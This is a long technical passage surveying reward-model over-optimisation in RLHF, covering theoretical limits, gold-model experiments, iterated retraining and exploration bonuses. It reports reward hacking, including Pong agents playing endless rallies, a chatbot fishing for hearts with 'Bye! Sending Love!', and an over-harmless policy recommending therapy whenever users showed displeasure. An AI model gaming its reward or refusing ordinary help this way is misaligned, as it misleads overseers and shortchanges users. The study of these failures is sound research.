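The limit on information comes from counting answers. *M* comparisons involve at most 2M different answers and carry no information about any others, so picking an answer that wasn't compared gains nothing on average. The policy can do no better than pick the best suitable answer among those compared, and on average at most 2pM of them are suitable. The exponential of a maximum is no larger than the sum of the exponentials, so the average of exp(t × best value) is at most (1 + 2pM) · exp(t²σ²/2), where the 1 covers the option of falling back on an average answer. Taking logarithms gives the same inequality as before with log(1 + 2pM) in place of *K*, so the gain is at most σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)).

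Aouad and colleagues also show that a policy can get close to this ceiling. Comparing every pair among about √(2M) answers uses up the *M* comparisons and produces a full ranking. Picking the highest-ranked suitable answer, within the KL budget, then gives a gain of roughly σ√(2 · min{K, log(p√(2M))}) when *K* and *M* are large. This is within a factor of about 1.4 of the ceiling, because the logarithm of √M is half the logarithm of *M*. If judges make random Bradley–Terry errors, the same formula eventually applies, but it takes more comparisons.

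The logarithm and the square root together make extra data very weak at raising the ceiling:

| Comparisons | Ceiling if p = 1 | Largest useful K if p = 1 | Ceiling if p = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3.9σ | 7.6 nats | 2.5σ |
| 10,000 | 4.5σ | 9.9 nats | 3.3σ |
| 100,000 | 4.9σ | 12.2 nats | 3.9σ |
| 1,000,000 | 5.4σ | 14.5 nats | 4.5σ |

With p = 1, a thousand times more comparisons raise the ceiling by a factor of only about 1.4. With p = 0.01, the ceiling is lower, but the same increase raises it by a factor of 1.8. The useful KL budget grows with log M, by 2.3 nats for each tenfold increase in comparisons. For best-of-n, each such increase makes it worth drawing about ten times as many samples.

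The theory explains how high true quality can go, but not why it then falls. In the construction that approaches the ceiling, each answer's proxy score is its expected true value given all the comparisons. This proxy has no winner's curse, so a larger budget never does harm and the gain levels off. The fall in experiments must therefore come from reward models that do not use their data ideally, or from errors that the theory does not include. The proof also assumes that people choose the pairs without regard to true value, and Aouad and colleagues leave adaptive data collection to future work.

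### Testing the ceiling on reward models

Aouad and colleagues tested the predicted dependence on data using a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 billion, 1.7 billion and 4 billion. They took 1,000 prompts that people had written to chatbots on a public comparison site and drew 600 answers to each from a 4-billion-parameter language model. They then used the gold model to compare 300 pairs of answers per prompt, which gave 300,000 comparisons. They trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 of these, then ran best-of-*n* on 128 new prompts with up to 8,192 answers per prompt. For each proxy, they recorded the highest average gold score at any *n*.

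These peak scores closely followed a straight line when plotted against √(log M). With perfectly consistent labels, the line accounted for 97% to 99% of the variation, depending on the proxy's size. For the smallest proxy, it accounted for 99.2%, compared with 80% for a line in √M and 57% for a line in *M*. Replacing best-of-n with an idealised form of reinforcement learning made almost no difference. When simulated noise reversed a third of the labels, the line accounted for about 95% to 96% of the variation for the two smaller proxies.

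The experiment is strong evidence that returns to data diminish very quickly, but weaker evidence for the exact formula. A line in log M fitted the smallest proxy almost as well as a line in √(log M) (99.0%), and slightly better when labels were noisy. The two are hard to tell apart because √(log M) only goes from 2.5 to 3.6 over this range, although the square root fitted the larger proxies better when labels were consistent. Each line's intercept was fitted freely, so the experiment tested the shape of the curve but not the predicted ratio between gains.

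Every increase in the number of comparisons, *M*, came from adding prompts with 300 comparisons each, so the smallest dataset covered two prompts and the largest covered 1,000. The results therefore do not show what would happen if developers collected more comparisons on the same prompts.

The model also matches the experiment only loosely. In the theory, comparisons carry no information about answers outside the data, but every answer in the final test was new. The proxies must have generalised from the text of the answers they had seen. No one has measured that ability, and *p* is only a rough stand-in for it.

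### What a gold model leaves out

The gold model in such experiments is itself a learned proxy for human preferences. In the riddle example, it scored the pothole answer above "A sponge", which most people would consider correct, so the experiment counts the pothole answer as an improvement. Researchers often justify using a gold model in place of people by pointing out that it is much larger than the proxies. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF (2025)*, a study of repeated retraining, treats a gold model of 7 billion parameters as a fair stand-in for people because its proxies have only 70 million to 160 million. A large size gap makes the gold model harder for the proxies to imitate, but it doesn't make the gold model match human preferences more closely.

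Consistent judgements from a gold model can also hide over-optimisation entirely. *AlpacaFarm* (2023) describes an experiment that used each of three sources of judgements both to train reward models and to evaluate the optimised policies. Win rates rose and then fell with judgements from 16 paid crowdworkers, but showed no fall with judgements from a single GPT-4 prompt, even though GPT-4 agreed with the human majority slightly more often than an individual person did.

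The likely reason is that GPT-4's judgements varied much less than people's. A single human judgement differed from the majority of three others 35% of the time, compared with 10% for GPT-4. When the researchers combined 13 different simulated judges and reversed a quarter of their choices at random, over-optimisation reappeared. They suspect that inconsistent labels make the reward model less accurate, and that optimisation then exploits its errors. Inconsistency cannot be the only cause, since Gao and colleagues saw a clear fall in true quality with perfectly consistent labels.

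The choice of judge also changed which method looked better. GPT-4 rated best-of-1,024 much better than reinforcement learning, but human judges preferred reinforcement learning. When humans compared each method's outputs with those of an OpenAI model, the policy trained by reinforcement learning won 55% of comparisons, best-of-1,024 won 51% and the starting policy won 44%.

*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) reports the same rise and fall on a set of school mathematics problems, where answers can be scored without a judge. Accuracy first increases and then decreases as best-of-n draws more answers. The pattern is therefore not an artefact of gold models, at least for questions with a single right answer.

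### Checks with human judges

Human checks of the whole curve are still rare. In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) ran full training with different reward models and had members of the public compare the results. They call this the best test of a reward model but too expensive for routine use, so they propose cheaper measures that predict its outcome.

The start of the curve is easier to check. Choi, Nam and Lee (2026), in *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*, used existing collections of summaries, translations and stories that several people had rated. They gave more weight to texts with high proxy scores and calculated how much the average human rating rose. For small KL divergences, they prove that the gain is approximately

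A√KL + B·KL

which is the best-of-n formula of Gao and colleagues, with *A* in place of α and *B* in place of −β. *A* equals √2 times the correlation between proxy and human ratings, times the standard deviation of the human ratings. A perfect proxy would therefore start out along the ceiling σ√(2K), and a proxy with a correlation of 0.5 would gain half as much.

After estimating *A* and *B* from 30% of the texts, the researchers predicted the gain on the rest. The typical error was 4% to 10% of the average gain when one person's ratings were the proxy and the other people's were the standard, and 17% when GPT-4o supplied the proxy scores. But they tested the prediction only up to 0.1 nats, and even best-of-2 reaches 0.19. Correlation with human ratings therefore predicts the first small gains quite well, but these results don't show where the peak is.

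The largest recent test with real users found a failure that gold-model experiments could not. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict whether users of Meta's chatbot would react to a reply with a heart. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, the reward model's average score correlated at 0.95 with changes in the rate of hearts. They then trained two new versions, one with a small weight on this score and one with three times that weight, alongside rewards for helpfulness and safety. In a live trial with at least a million prompts per version, hearts rose by 9.7% with the smaller weight and 28% with the larger, compared with a version trained without the score.

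Optimising models to receive more hearts from users worked, and stronger optimisation increased hearts further. However, scores for helpfulness and safety fell, and helpfulness fell further in the version that gave hearts more weight. These scores came from reward models, so they are not direct evidence of what users thought. Over-optimised models also began ending replies with phrases such as "Bye! Sending Love!" Users often give hearts when a conversation ends happily, so a model can get more of them by saying goodbye. The reward model had correctly predicted the direction of users' reactions. The error was treating hearts as a measure of what users wanted, and a larger sample of hearts would not have corrected it.

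## Retraining the model on what the optimised policy produces

Iterated RLHF uses the optimised policy's answers to find the reward model's errors. The optimised policy gives many answers that the reward model overrates, so comparisons of this policy's answers should correct the errors faster than more comparisons of the reference policy's answers.

### Coverage

An inequality makes the argument precise. For a given prompt, let μ(y) be the probability of answer *y* in the judged data, π(y) its probability under the optimised policy, and e(y) the reward model's error on it. Then

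average of e² under π = Σ μ(y) · [π(y)/μ(y)] · e(y)² ≤ C × (average of e² in the judged data)

where C is the largest value of π(y)/μ(y) for any answer. If C is large, a reward model can be very accurate on its training data and still make large errors under the new policy. Fresh comparisons help by making C smaller.

Suppose the reward model overrates one in 1,000 of the reference policy's answers by three points and scores the rest exactly. Its mean squared error on the reference policy's answers is 0.009. If optimisation raises the share of overrated answers to one half, C is 500 and the mean squared error rises to 4.5. The table shows what 10,000 comparisons would contain for each source of answers.

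| Source of the compared answers | Share overrated | C | Comparisons of an overrated answer with an ordinary one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0.1% | 500 | 20 |
| Half from each policy | 25% | 2 | 2,510 |
| Optimised policy | 50% | 1 | 5,000 |

The last column matters because only comparisons between the two kinds of answer show how far apart their scores should be. A policy that has lost its variety produces few such comparisons. If 99% of its answers were overrated, only about 200 of the 10,000 pairs would contain one answer of each kind.

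Old comparisons can stay in the data with little harm. If a share *s* of the judged answers comes from the current policy, every answer is at least *s* times as common in the data as under that policy, so C is at most 1/*s*. For example, if only a quarter of the answers come from the current policy, C is at most 4.

*The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) extends this reasoning from the reward model's errors to the quality of the trained policy. If the reward model's mean squared error on the data is ε, the policy's true reward minus the KL penalty falls short of the best possible value by at most a constant times C√ε. In simple statistical models, ε is inversely proportional to the number of comparisons, so offsetting a tenfold increase in C would take a hundred times as many comparisons from the old source.

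A KL penalty does not keep C small. In the earlier example with heavy-tailed rewards, a divergence of about 0.02 nats was enough to make some answers roughly 900 million times as common. In general, according to Song and colleagues, an answer with probability *p* under the new policy can be around exp(KL/*p*) times as common as it was before.

These are worst-case bounds, and a reward model that generalises well will make smaller errors. They also apply only to a policy that the data cover. After refitting, optimisation moves the policy towards whatever the new model overrates, and C can grow again. (Answers that the model underrates are a separate problem, since the policy stops producing them.)

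### Feedback during training in games

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) tested whether the timing of human feedback matters. Its agents played Atari video games or controlled simulated robots. People watched pairs of clips lasting one or two seconds and chose the better clip in each pair. A reward model learned from these choices, and the agent trained on the model's scores. These steps ran at the same time, so people kept seeing recent behaviour. With 700 human comparisons per task, the robots did nearly as well as robots trained on the tasks' true reward.

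The experimenters collected all the comparisons at the beginning of training instead. A program replaced the human judges and always preferred the clip with the higher true reward. The agents performed poorly. In Pong, a table-tennis game, some learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and played extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence. The reward model had captured only part of the true reward, and these agents had maximised that part.

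The labels were consistent, so noisy judges cannot explain this failure. The result also does not depend on a gold model, since the score comes from the game itself. But the agents began by acting at random, so the early clips contained little competent play. In RLHF for language models, by contrast, the reference policy already gives reasonable answers, so the first comparisons cover more of the relevant behaviour.

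In their main experiments, Christiano and colleagues halved the rate of comparisons each time the length of training doubled, so the second million steps received as many comparisons as the next two million. They wanted a good reward model from the start, but also enough later comparisons to keep up with new behaviour.

### Updating an incomplete objective

Repeated correction can work even if no single proxy could represent the true objective. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) analyse a person who cares about several attributes of the world but can include only some of them in the proxy. Resources are limited, so raising one attribute eventually means lowering another. They prove that optimising such a fixed proxy eventually pushes true value below any chosen level. The proof assumes that pushing the world far enough in any direction is either impossible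 or undesirable, and that an omitted attribute can fall low enough.

One example is a recommendation system with four attributes: ad revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being. True value is the sum of the four. No attribute can fall below zero, and their squares can add up to at most 100. The attributes start at 2, 4, 6 and 6.6, for a total of 18.6. The highest possible total is 20, with each attribute at 5. If the system maximises only ad revenue and engagement quality, the total rises at first because these two start lowest. It then falls to 14.1, with those two at about 7.1 each and the others at zero.

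The person can do better by revising the proxy at regular intervals. Each new proxy should contain the attributes that currently add most to true value per unit of resources, which in this example are the two scarcest. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that true value then keeps rising, provided the system wastes no resources and changes things slowly enough that the proxy stays a good guide until the next revision. If the system can waste resources, the only safe strategy in the worst case is to switch it off immediately.

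The guarantee can end before the system reaches the best state. With two attributes in the proxy, it ends when the three scarcest attributes are equal, for instance at 4.3, 4.3, 4.3 and 6.6, a total of 19.6. To reach 20, the system must trade the most plentiful attribute for the scarcest and leave everything else unchanged. According to the paper, this will be hard to ensure in practice because the attributes to leave unchanged may be numerous and unknown.

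The theorem also assumes that the person always knows which attributes currently matter most, whereas a reward model has to learn this from comparisons. The condition on speed is still relevant to RLHF, because the further a policy moves between rounds, the more likely it is to have moved beyond where the last reward model was reliable.

### Weekly rounds with human judges

In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic found that their reward models became less reliable at high scores. They suspected that the data contained too few very good answers, so they tried repeated rounds of retraining with a large language model and human judges.

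The researchers trained the best policy they could and asked crowdworkers to chat with it, choosing between two answers at each turn. They added these comparisons to the earlier ones, trained new reward models and policies, and repeated the process roughly once a week for about five weeks. This produced 22,000 comparisons of helpfulness, in addition to the earlier 44,000 from a model without RLHF and 52,000 from best-of-n sampling, usually with n = 16. Because optimised policies give less varied answers, the researchers often had several versions in use at once.

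Crowdworkers clearly preferred the resulting model to one trained only on the earlier data, but its training had also used about 20% more comparisons and better settings. Bai and colleagues therefore ran a controlled test with identical training settings and two datasets of about 44,000 comparisons each. One dataset contained only answers from the original model, and the other had equal parts from the original model, best-of-n sampling and the weekly rounds. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy trained on the mixture.

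This is good evidence that the source of the answers matters, not only the number of comparisons. It does not show how much of the gain came from the weekly rounds, because best-of-n sampling supplied another third of the mixture. The researchers also thought the crowdworkers had probably improved during the project, so the later comparisons may have been more accurate.

Later comparisons were harder to predict. The final reward model predicted the human choice 74% of the time for answers from the original model, 70% for best-of-n answers and 67% for answers from the weekly rounds. The researchers attribute this decline to the difficulty of telling good answers apart. The weekly rounds also did not remove over-optimisation. Crowdworkers' ratings of the new policies rose during training, but by less than the reward model predicted.

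An earlier problem in the same project shows that what judges are asked also limits what new data can correct. Some policies had over-optimised for harmlessness and recommended therapy or professional help whenever a user expressed any displeasure. To explore the model's weaknesses, the team had asked crowdworkers to provoke harmful answers and choose the *more* harmful of each pair. The conversations therefore continued from bad answers, and the data contained little evidence of what a thoughtful reply to a harmful request looks like. More comparisons of this kind would not have filled that gap. The team partly fixed the problem by training on more requests for help, and planned to ask crowdworkers to choose the best answer instead.

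According to *RLHF Workflow* (2024), the projects behind Claude and Meta's LLaMA-2 showed that repeated rounds can improve models significantly, but outside researchers could not fully access the data, models or training details. Experiments with gold models are easier to control and repeat.

### Four rounds with a gold model

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, by Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, is the most detailed controlled study of the cycle. Their policy had 410 million parameters, and their reward models had 70 million or 160 million. In each of four rounds, the current policy gave two answers to each of 1,000 instructions, and a gold model with 7 billion parameters chose the better one. The researchers then trained a new reward model and optimised a policy against it for 6,000 steps. They tested the policy on 2,000 new instructions and ran most versions with eight random seeds.

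The KL penalty had a weight β of only 0.0001, so even a divergence of 200 nats reduced the training reward by just 0.02. The policies could therefore diverge much further than is practical with best-of-n sampling, which would need about 10⁸⁷ samples to reach 200 nats.

Anyone who runs several rounds has to decide what to carry over from one to the next. Wolf and colleagues tested three such choices.

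| Choice | Options | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons for training the reward model | Newest 1,000; 1,000 sampled equally from all rounds; all rounds pooled | Pooling was best, mainly between 50 and 200 nats |
| Score to optimise | Newest reward model; average or lowest score of all reward models so far; one model with their averaged weights | Little difference with 70 million parameters; average and lowest scores improved most with 160 million |
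| Starting policy | Reference policy; previous policy; a blend of earlier policies' weights | The reference policy was the most reliable |

In the first round, the gold score collapsed below zero beyond about 200 nats of divergence. By the fourth round, policies that started from the reference kept a positive gold score even at high divergence, regardless of which comparisons the reward model was trained on. The gap between proxy and gold scores had also narrowed.

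Pooling may have performed best simply because it used more data. By the fourth round, the pooled reward model had 4,000 comparisons, while the others still had 1,000. Gao and colleagues had found that reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. If a similar threshold applied here, pooling was the only method that crossed it. Training a reward model on 4,000 comparisons of the reference policy's answers would have helped to show whether the amount of data explained the result.

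Training the reward model on only the newest comparisons tests exploration more cleanly. The reward model then had 1,000 comparisons in the fourth round, as in the first, and the policy again started from the reference. The main difference was that the compared answers came from an optimised policy, and this was enough to prevent the collapse. The result rests on four seeds instead of eight, but agrees with Anthropic's controlled test, which also kept the number of comparisons fixed.

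Most methods improved little after the third round, and some over-optimisation remained after the fourth in every version. Diminishing returns are unsurprising when the data are pooled, because each round adds a smaller share of the total. The second round doubled the number of comparisons, but the fourth raised it by a third.

Average scores can hide errors on the few highest-scoring answers, so the researchers also compared the full distributions of proxy and gold scores, after rescaling both to the same mean and variance. In every round, the two distributions first became more alike as the policy approached the answers in the training data, then less alike at high KL divergence. Coverage explains this pattern, because a policy that starts from the reference passes through the region that earlier policies explored, where the reward model has seen comparisons, and eventually leaves it.

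The experiment has the usual limits of a gold model, such as its perfectly consistent judgements. The models are also tiny by current standards, so the figures of 200 nats and three rounds are unlikely to carry over to larger systems.

### Recovering an over-optimised policy

A better reward model does not necessarily repair a policy that has already over-optimised. When Wolf and colleagues continued training from the previous round's policy, it over-optimised again in the second round and never recovered, with an average gold score at or below zero in the third and fourth rounds. Policies that restarted from the reference policy, with comparisons sampled in the same way, improved in every round.

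The researchers blame the loss of variety in the policy's answers. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen answers that the policy still produces, so a reward model that now scores good answers correctly has little effect if the policy has almost stopped producing them. Two answers from such a policy are also likely to share a flaw, which makes comparing them less informative.

Blending the policy's weights with those it had at the start of the round worked better. The average gold score rose steadily, especially with the larger reward model, but blending did not recover the runs that had over-optimised most severely. After four rounds, it still scored lower than restarting from the reference, though the researchers suspect it might catch up with more rounds.

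Restarting discards what the previous policy learned and limits how far the new one can move within a round. But the comparisons are kept, and they contain the new information about preferences. Anthropic also trained new policies in its weekly rounds instead of continuing to train the old ones.

### Whether the rounds converge

Ideally, the cycle would reach a reward model that stays the same after developers optimise a policy against it, collect comparisons of the policy's answers and refit. In performative prediction, the study of models whose use alters the data they are later applied to, such a model is called stable.

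One theorem in that field guarantees steady convergence to a stable model if the training loss is smooth and strongly convex, and if a small change in the reward model causes only a small change in the policy's answers. Wolf and colleagues note that reinforcement learning generally breaks the last condition, so convergence is not guaranteed.

With a weak KL penalty, even a modest difference in score strongly affects which answers the policy gives, so refitting the reward model can make the policy give quite different answers, which the comparisons may not cover. A stronger penalty makes the rounds more likely to settle, but also limits how much each round can improve the policy. Even a stable reward model may be wrong about answers that its policy never gives, and some feedback loops entrench such errors.

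### Reweighting old comparisons

New rounds supply two things at once: answers typical of the current policy, and new human judgements. Reweighting old comparisons isolates the effect of the first. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, refit the reward model to the original comparisons, but give more weight to pairs that the current policy would be likely to produce. The weight for a pair of answers *a* and *b* is

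w = [π(a) / π_ref(a)] × [π(b) / π_ref(b)]

The method addresses a problem that would remain even with unlimited comparisons. A reward model that cannot represent human preferences exactly will make errors on some answers, and ordinary training makes it most accurate on those the reference policy gives most often. Once optimisation has changed the policy, it would be better for the reward model to be most accurate on the answers the new policy gives most often. If the reward model could represent preferences exactly, unlimited comparisons from the reference policy would be enough, and reweighting them would not help.

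In the example with one overrated answer in 1,000, the 10,000 comparisons of reference answers include 20 between an overrated answer and an ordinary one. Each of these gets a weight of about 250, so together they count as about 5,000 comparisons, but they still record only 20 human choices. If people prefer the ordinary answer 75% of the time, 20 choices measure that share to within about 19 percentage points, while 5,000 new choices would measure it to within about 1. If the old data contain no overrated answers, reweighting cannot add any.

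Ackermann and colleagues prove an error bound that grows in proportion to the largest weight. That weight can be as high as C², because each weight is the product of two ratios. Reweighting is therefore least dependable when coverage is poorest.

The method worked well in a small demonstration with a two-dimensional action and a reward model with four hidden units. Ordinary training improved true reward and then stalled, whereas two reweighted refits brought the policy close to the best possible. The language-model results also look strong. A 1-billion-parameter model beat the dataset's own summaries 62.9% of the time after standard reinforcement learning and 73.6% after two refits, averaged over three seeds and judged by an 8-billion-parameter gold model. In a single run of a chatbot task with a different model, the win rate rose only from 66.1% to 69.5%.

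It is unclear how much of this gain comes from reweighting. To keep a few comparisons from dominating, the researchers raised the weights to the power 0.001, which turns a weight of one million into 1.014. The refitted reward models therefore learned from almost equally weighted data. The method also changes the KL penalty, which at each stage measures divergence from the latest policy instead of the original one. A test with a single seed separated some of these effects.

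| Training method | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Standard reinforcement learning | 59.6% |
| Resetting the optimiser and value estimates | 60.0% |
| Measuring KL divergence from the latest policy | 67.5% |
| Full method, one refit | 68.6% |
| Full method, two refits | 71.7% |

Moving the reference point for the KL penalty accounted for 7.9 of the 9.0 points that the full method, with one refit, added to the win rate. Weakening the original penalty did not do as well as the full method. The experiments did not include a refit with exactly equal weights, so they do not show whether the remaining gain comes from reweighting. They also did not include a round of fresh judgements, so they cannot show how much of the benefit of exploration is recovered by reweighting.

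Refitting the reward model on new answers without new human judgements is unreliable too. Ackermann and colleagues also tested a method that samples answers from the current policy, labels them automatically and then refits the reward model. It did worse than standard reinforcement learning in three of the four settings they tried.

Unlabelled answers can still help keep a policy where the existing comparisons are informative. DPO controls KL divergence only indirectly, through the answers in its dataset. Song and colleagues added a KL penalty measured on fresh samples from the policy. For a summarisation model with 2.8 billion parameters, this reduced the divergence from 69 to 49 nats and raised the win rate, with GPT-4 as judge, from 44% to 50.5%. The improvement came from holding the policy closer to the reference, and the method collected no new evidence about human preferences.

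## Choosing what to explore

When people judge the current policy's answers, they find many that the reward model overrates, because optimisation makes those answers common. They find far fewer that it underrates, because the policy seldom gives them. Those answers are therefore seldom judged, and their scores stay too low. To find them, developers need a way of choosing what to judge that does not rely only on the current scores.

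### A good answer that greedy testing misses

Suppose a prompt has five possible answers, A to E, and judging an answer reveals its true value. The system starts with an estimate for each answer and always submits the one with the highest estimate.

The system tries B first because its estimate, 9, is the highest, but B is only worth 4. E then has the highest estimate, 6, but is only worth 3. C is next, and its estimate of 5 is correct. C still has the highest estimate after being judged, so the system settles on it and never tries D, the best answer.

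Now suppose the system adds a bonus of 2 to the estimate of every answer that nobody has judged. It still tests B, E and C, and each loses its bonus. D then scores 6 and C scores 5, so the system tests D and finds it is worth 7. A scores 5 with its bonus and remains untested.

| Answer | True value | First estimate | After greedy testing | After testing with a bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 3 | 3 (untested) | 3 (untested) |
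| B | 4 | 9 | 4 | 4 |
| C | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| D | 7 | 4 | 4 (untested) | 7 |
| E | 3 | 6 | 3 | 3 |

With the bonus, the system uses one extra judgement and gains two points of true value. D overtakes C only if the bonus is more than 1. If it is more than 4, the system would also waste a judgement on A.

Greedy testing eliminates over-optimisation in this example, because the chosen answer ends up worth exactly what the system estimates. But it can miss a better answer. Exploration can therefore improve results without reducing over-optimisation, so experiments need to measure the two effects separately.

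A language model is not completely greedy, because it samples its answers at random. But when β is small, even C's one-point lead makes D extremely rare. Passive exploration relies on this random sampling to find answers like D. According to *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* (Li, Oh and Li, 2025), the number of comparisons it needs can grow exponentially with 1/β.

A real reward model generalises, so a judgement of an answer similar to D might also raise D's score. This makes the problem less severe than in the example, but only for good answers that resemble something people have judged.

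### Disagreement between reward models

A fixed bonus treats all untested answers alike, although the system may be much more uncertain about some than others. Ideally, the system would keep a posterior distribution, which assigns a probability to every reward function given the comparisons so far. This is impractical for a large network, so researchers often train an ensemble of reward models instead. The models are trained on the same comparisons but start from different random parameters. Their scores tend to be similar for answers like those in the data and to differ for other answers.

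Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Exploration for LLMs*, used ten small networks that all took the same language model's internal representation of an answer as input. Training pulled each network back towards its own starting parameters, which kept the ten from becoming identical. Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, used an ensemble with 100 members, but it added less than 5% to the number of parameters.

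Disagreement among the members of an ensemble is different from agreement that people are evenly split. If all members predict that people will choose the first of two answers 50% of the time, the next choice is as unpredictable as a coin toss, but observing it teaches the system almost nothing. If, for another pair, half the members predict 90% and the other half predict 10%, the average is again 50%, but one judgement in favour of the first answer makes the members that predicted 90% nine times as credible as the others. The average prediction, weighted by credibility, then rises to 82%.

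A method called infomax uses this difference to choose pairs. It draws many answers to a prompt, computes each member's predicted choice for every pair, and submits the pair whose predictions have the highest variance. The two pairs in this example have variances of 0 and 0.16. In an example from Asghari and colleagues, the prompt asks whether a comment is positive or negative. The method ranked "Positive." and "Positive sentiment." as the least informative pair, and "positive" and "Neutral." as the most informative.

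To be informative, a question also has to be one that people can answer. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) warns that some selection methods produce unnatural questions, such as a choice between a very bad attempt and an irrelevant one. Choosing questions by expected information helps, because a judgement provides more information when the person is more certain of it.

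### Thompson sampling

Infomax can use judgements to compare answers that are not worth choosing, such as A and E in the five-answer example, because the members might disagree strongly about which is better. Thompson sampling concentrates on answers that could be the best. *Shattering the Agent-Environment Interface for Fine-Tuning Inclusive Language Models* (2023) describes it as drawing one plausible hypothesis from the system's beliefs and acting as if it were true. With an ensemble, the system picks a member at random and follows its scores.

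Suppose the system has already tested B, E and C, and its estimates for A and D have normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 2. A random draw from its beliefs ranks D first about 29% of the time, A about 13% and C the rest, so the system will probably test D within a few rounds. Once D's value is known, A has only about a 2% chance of ranking first, so the system rarely tests it.

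A comparison requires two answers. In double Thompson sampling, the system picks a random member of the ensemble and takes the answer it scores highest, then does the same with another member. If both members score the same answer highest, the system redraws the second member. Each answer in the pair then has some chance of being the best.

### Adding optimism to the preference objective

Other methods need no ensemble, because they build the bonus into the fitting of the reward model. One is value-incentivised preference optimisation (VPO), proposed in 2024. As Li and Yan (2025) set it out in *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, each round chooses the reward function *r* that maximises

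log-likelihood of the comparisons under r + α · V(r)

where

V(r) = max over π of { E_π[r] − E_cal[r] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref) }

V(*r*) is the highest penalised reward that any policy could achieve if *r* were correct, measured relative to the average score of a fixed calibration policy. The number α sets the strength of the optimism. If several reward functions fit the comparisons about equally well, VPO selects the one with the highest V(*r*). Such a function can give untested answers higher scores without worsening the fit, which it could not do for thoroughly tested answers.

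The bonus has a simpler form. For the policy that is optimal under *r*, the score of an answer is β · log(π/π_ref) plus a constant *c* that depends only on the prompt. The policy's average score is therefore β · KL + c, and subtracting the penalty leaves *c*. The calibration policy's average score is c plus β times its average of log(π/π_ref). The constants cancel, so

V(r) = −β · E_cal[ log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) ]

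Maximising V(r) thus means making the calibration policy's answers less likely. If the reference policy serves as the calibration policy, the rule for training a policy directly on comparisons becomes

minimise DPO loss + κ · E_ref[ log π(y|x) ]

where κ sets the strength of the bonus. Exploratory preference optimisation (XPO), also from 2024, uses this form. The comparisons constrain the relative probabilities of answers that people have judged, so much of the probability that the bonus removes from common answers can move to answers that nobody has judged.

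Rafailov and colleagues attributed over-optimisation in DPO to the same movement of probability. An optimistic bonus is meant to cause this movement, because people are expected to judge the new answers before the next round. If D in the five-answer example were worth 1 instead of 7, the bonus would still lead the system to try it. If people then judged D, the system would have given only one bad answer, but without that judgement it would go on giving D. Methods that score uncertain answers lower are meant instead to limit harm when no further judgement is coming.

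### Why some bonuses have no effect

Li and colleagues argue that earlier theoretical work on such bonuses contains a mistake. Some of it defines the bonus without the calibration term, as the highest penalised reward any policy could achieve, which equals *c*. Adding a constant to every score raises *c* by the same amount but changes neither the fit to the comparisons nor the optimal policy. The bonus therefore does not favour one policy over another. They also prove that, for a family of divergences that can replace KL in the penalty, the bonus favours answers the reference policy already gives often, the reverse of what was intended.

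They propose a test for whether a bonus is optimistic. The rarer an answer has been in past sampling, the more strongly the bonus should push its probability upwards. Their general bonus passes this test. With a KL penalty, it takes the form

minimise DPO loss − κ · E_ref[ u(π(y|x)) ]

where *u* can be any function that stays above 1 and falls as the policy's probability for the answer rises. One choice is u = 2 − π. The bonus then pushes each answer's probability down in proportion to how often the reference policy gives that answer, so rare answers gain relative to common ones.

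The criticism applies to the theory more than to the methods in use. Li and colleagues note that practical versions of XPO, VPO and a similar method, SELM, include approximations that avoid the problem, and they show that these versions are special cases of the bonus they propose. They trained two language models for three rounds with each method, using an 8-billion-parameter reward model as the judge. The table gives win rates against the starting model for training with a KL penalty.

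| Method | Mistral | Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|
| DPO without a bonus | 78.4% | 73.1% |
| SELM | 77.6% | 74.2% |
| XPO | 79.7% | 72.4% |
| VPO | 78.6% | 71.6% |
| General bonus (three versions) | 79.7% to 81.0% | 74.3% to 75.0% |

The earlier bonuses helped in some cases and hurt in others, while the general bonus gave small gains of 1.2 to 2.6 points. Most measures of variety in the answers hardly changed. With two other divergences, the version of the bonus that fails the test did worse than no bonus in three of four comparisons, as the theory predicts.

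The general bonus helped more on difficult mathematics. Li and colleagues kept only training problems that a 7-billion-parameter model had failed to solve in two attempts, and used a program to check the answers. They then measured the share of test problems that the trained model solved at least once in 16 attempts. The bonus raised this share from 57% to about 62%, averaged over three sets of problems. Exploration should matter most on hard problems like these, because passive sampling seldom finds a correct answer.

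The test uses rarity as a proxy for uncertainty, but the two can differ. A meaningless string of characters is rare, yet the system may already predict with confidence that people will reject it. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (2026) gives an example in which an agent can either carry out an inspection or keep a randomly changing display active. A common bonus gives 1/√(N + 1) for an observation that the agent has already made *N* times. Over a long enough period, the agent receives more reward by watching the display, although it learns nothing from it. Similarly, a bonus for unusual wording could fill the comparisons with paraphrases.

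### Comparing answers that settle the uncertainty

Even a bonus that raises the right scores can fail if people then compare the wrong pairs of answers. Li and Yan show this with an example that has one good answer worth 1 and two poor answers worth 0. The reference policy gives all three equally often, and the calibration policy mostly gives the good one. VPO draws both answers in each comparison from its current policy.

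The first comparison has a 4/9 chance of leaving out the good answer. VPO then has no data comparing the poor answers with the good one, so it optimistically scores the poor answers far higher. As a result, the policy gives the good answer with a probability of at most exp(−r_max/β), where r_max is the highest score allowed. It keeps comparing the poor answers with each other, which provides no information about the good one.

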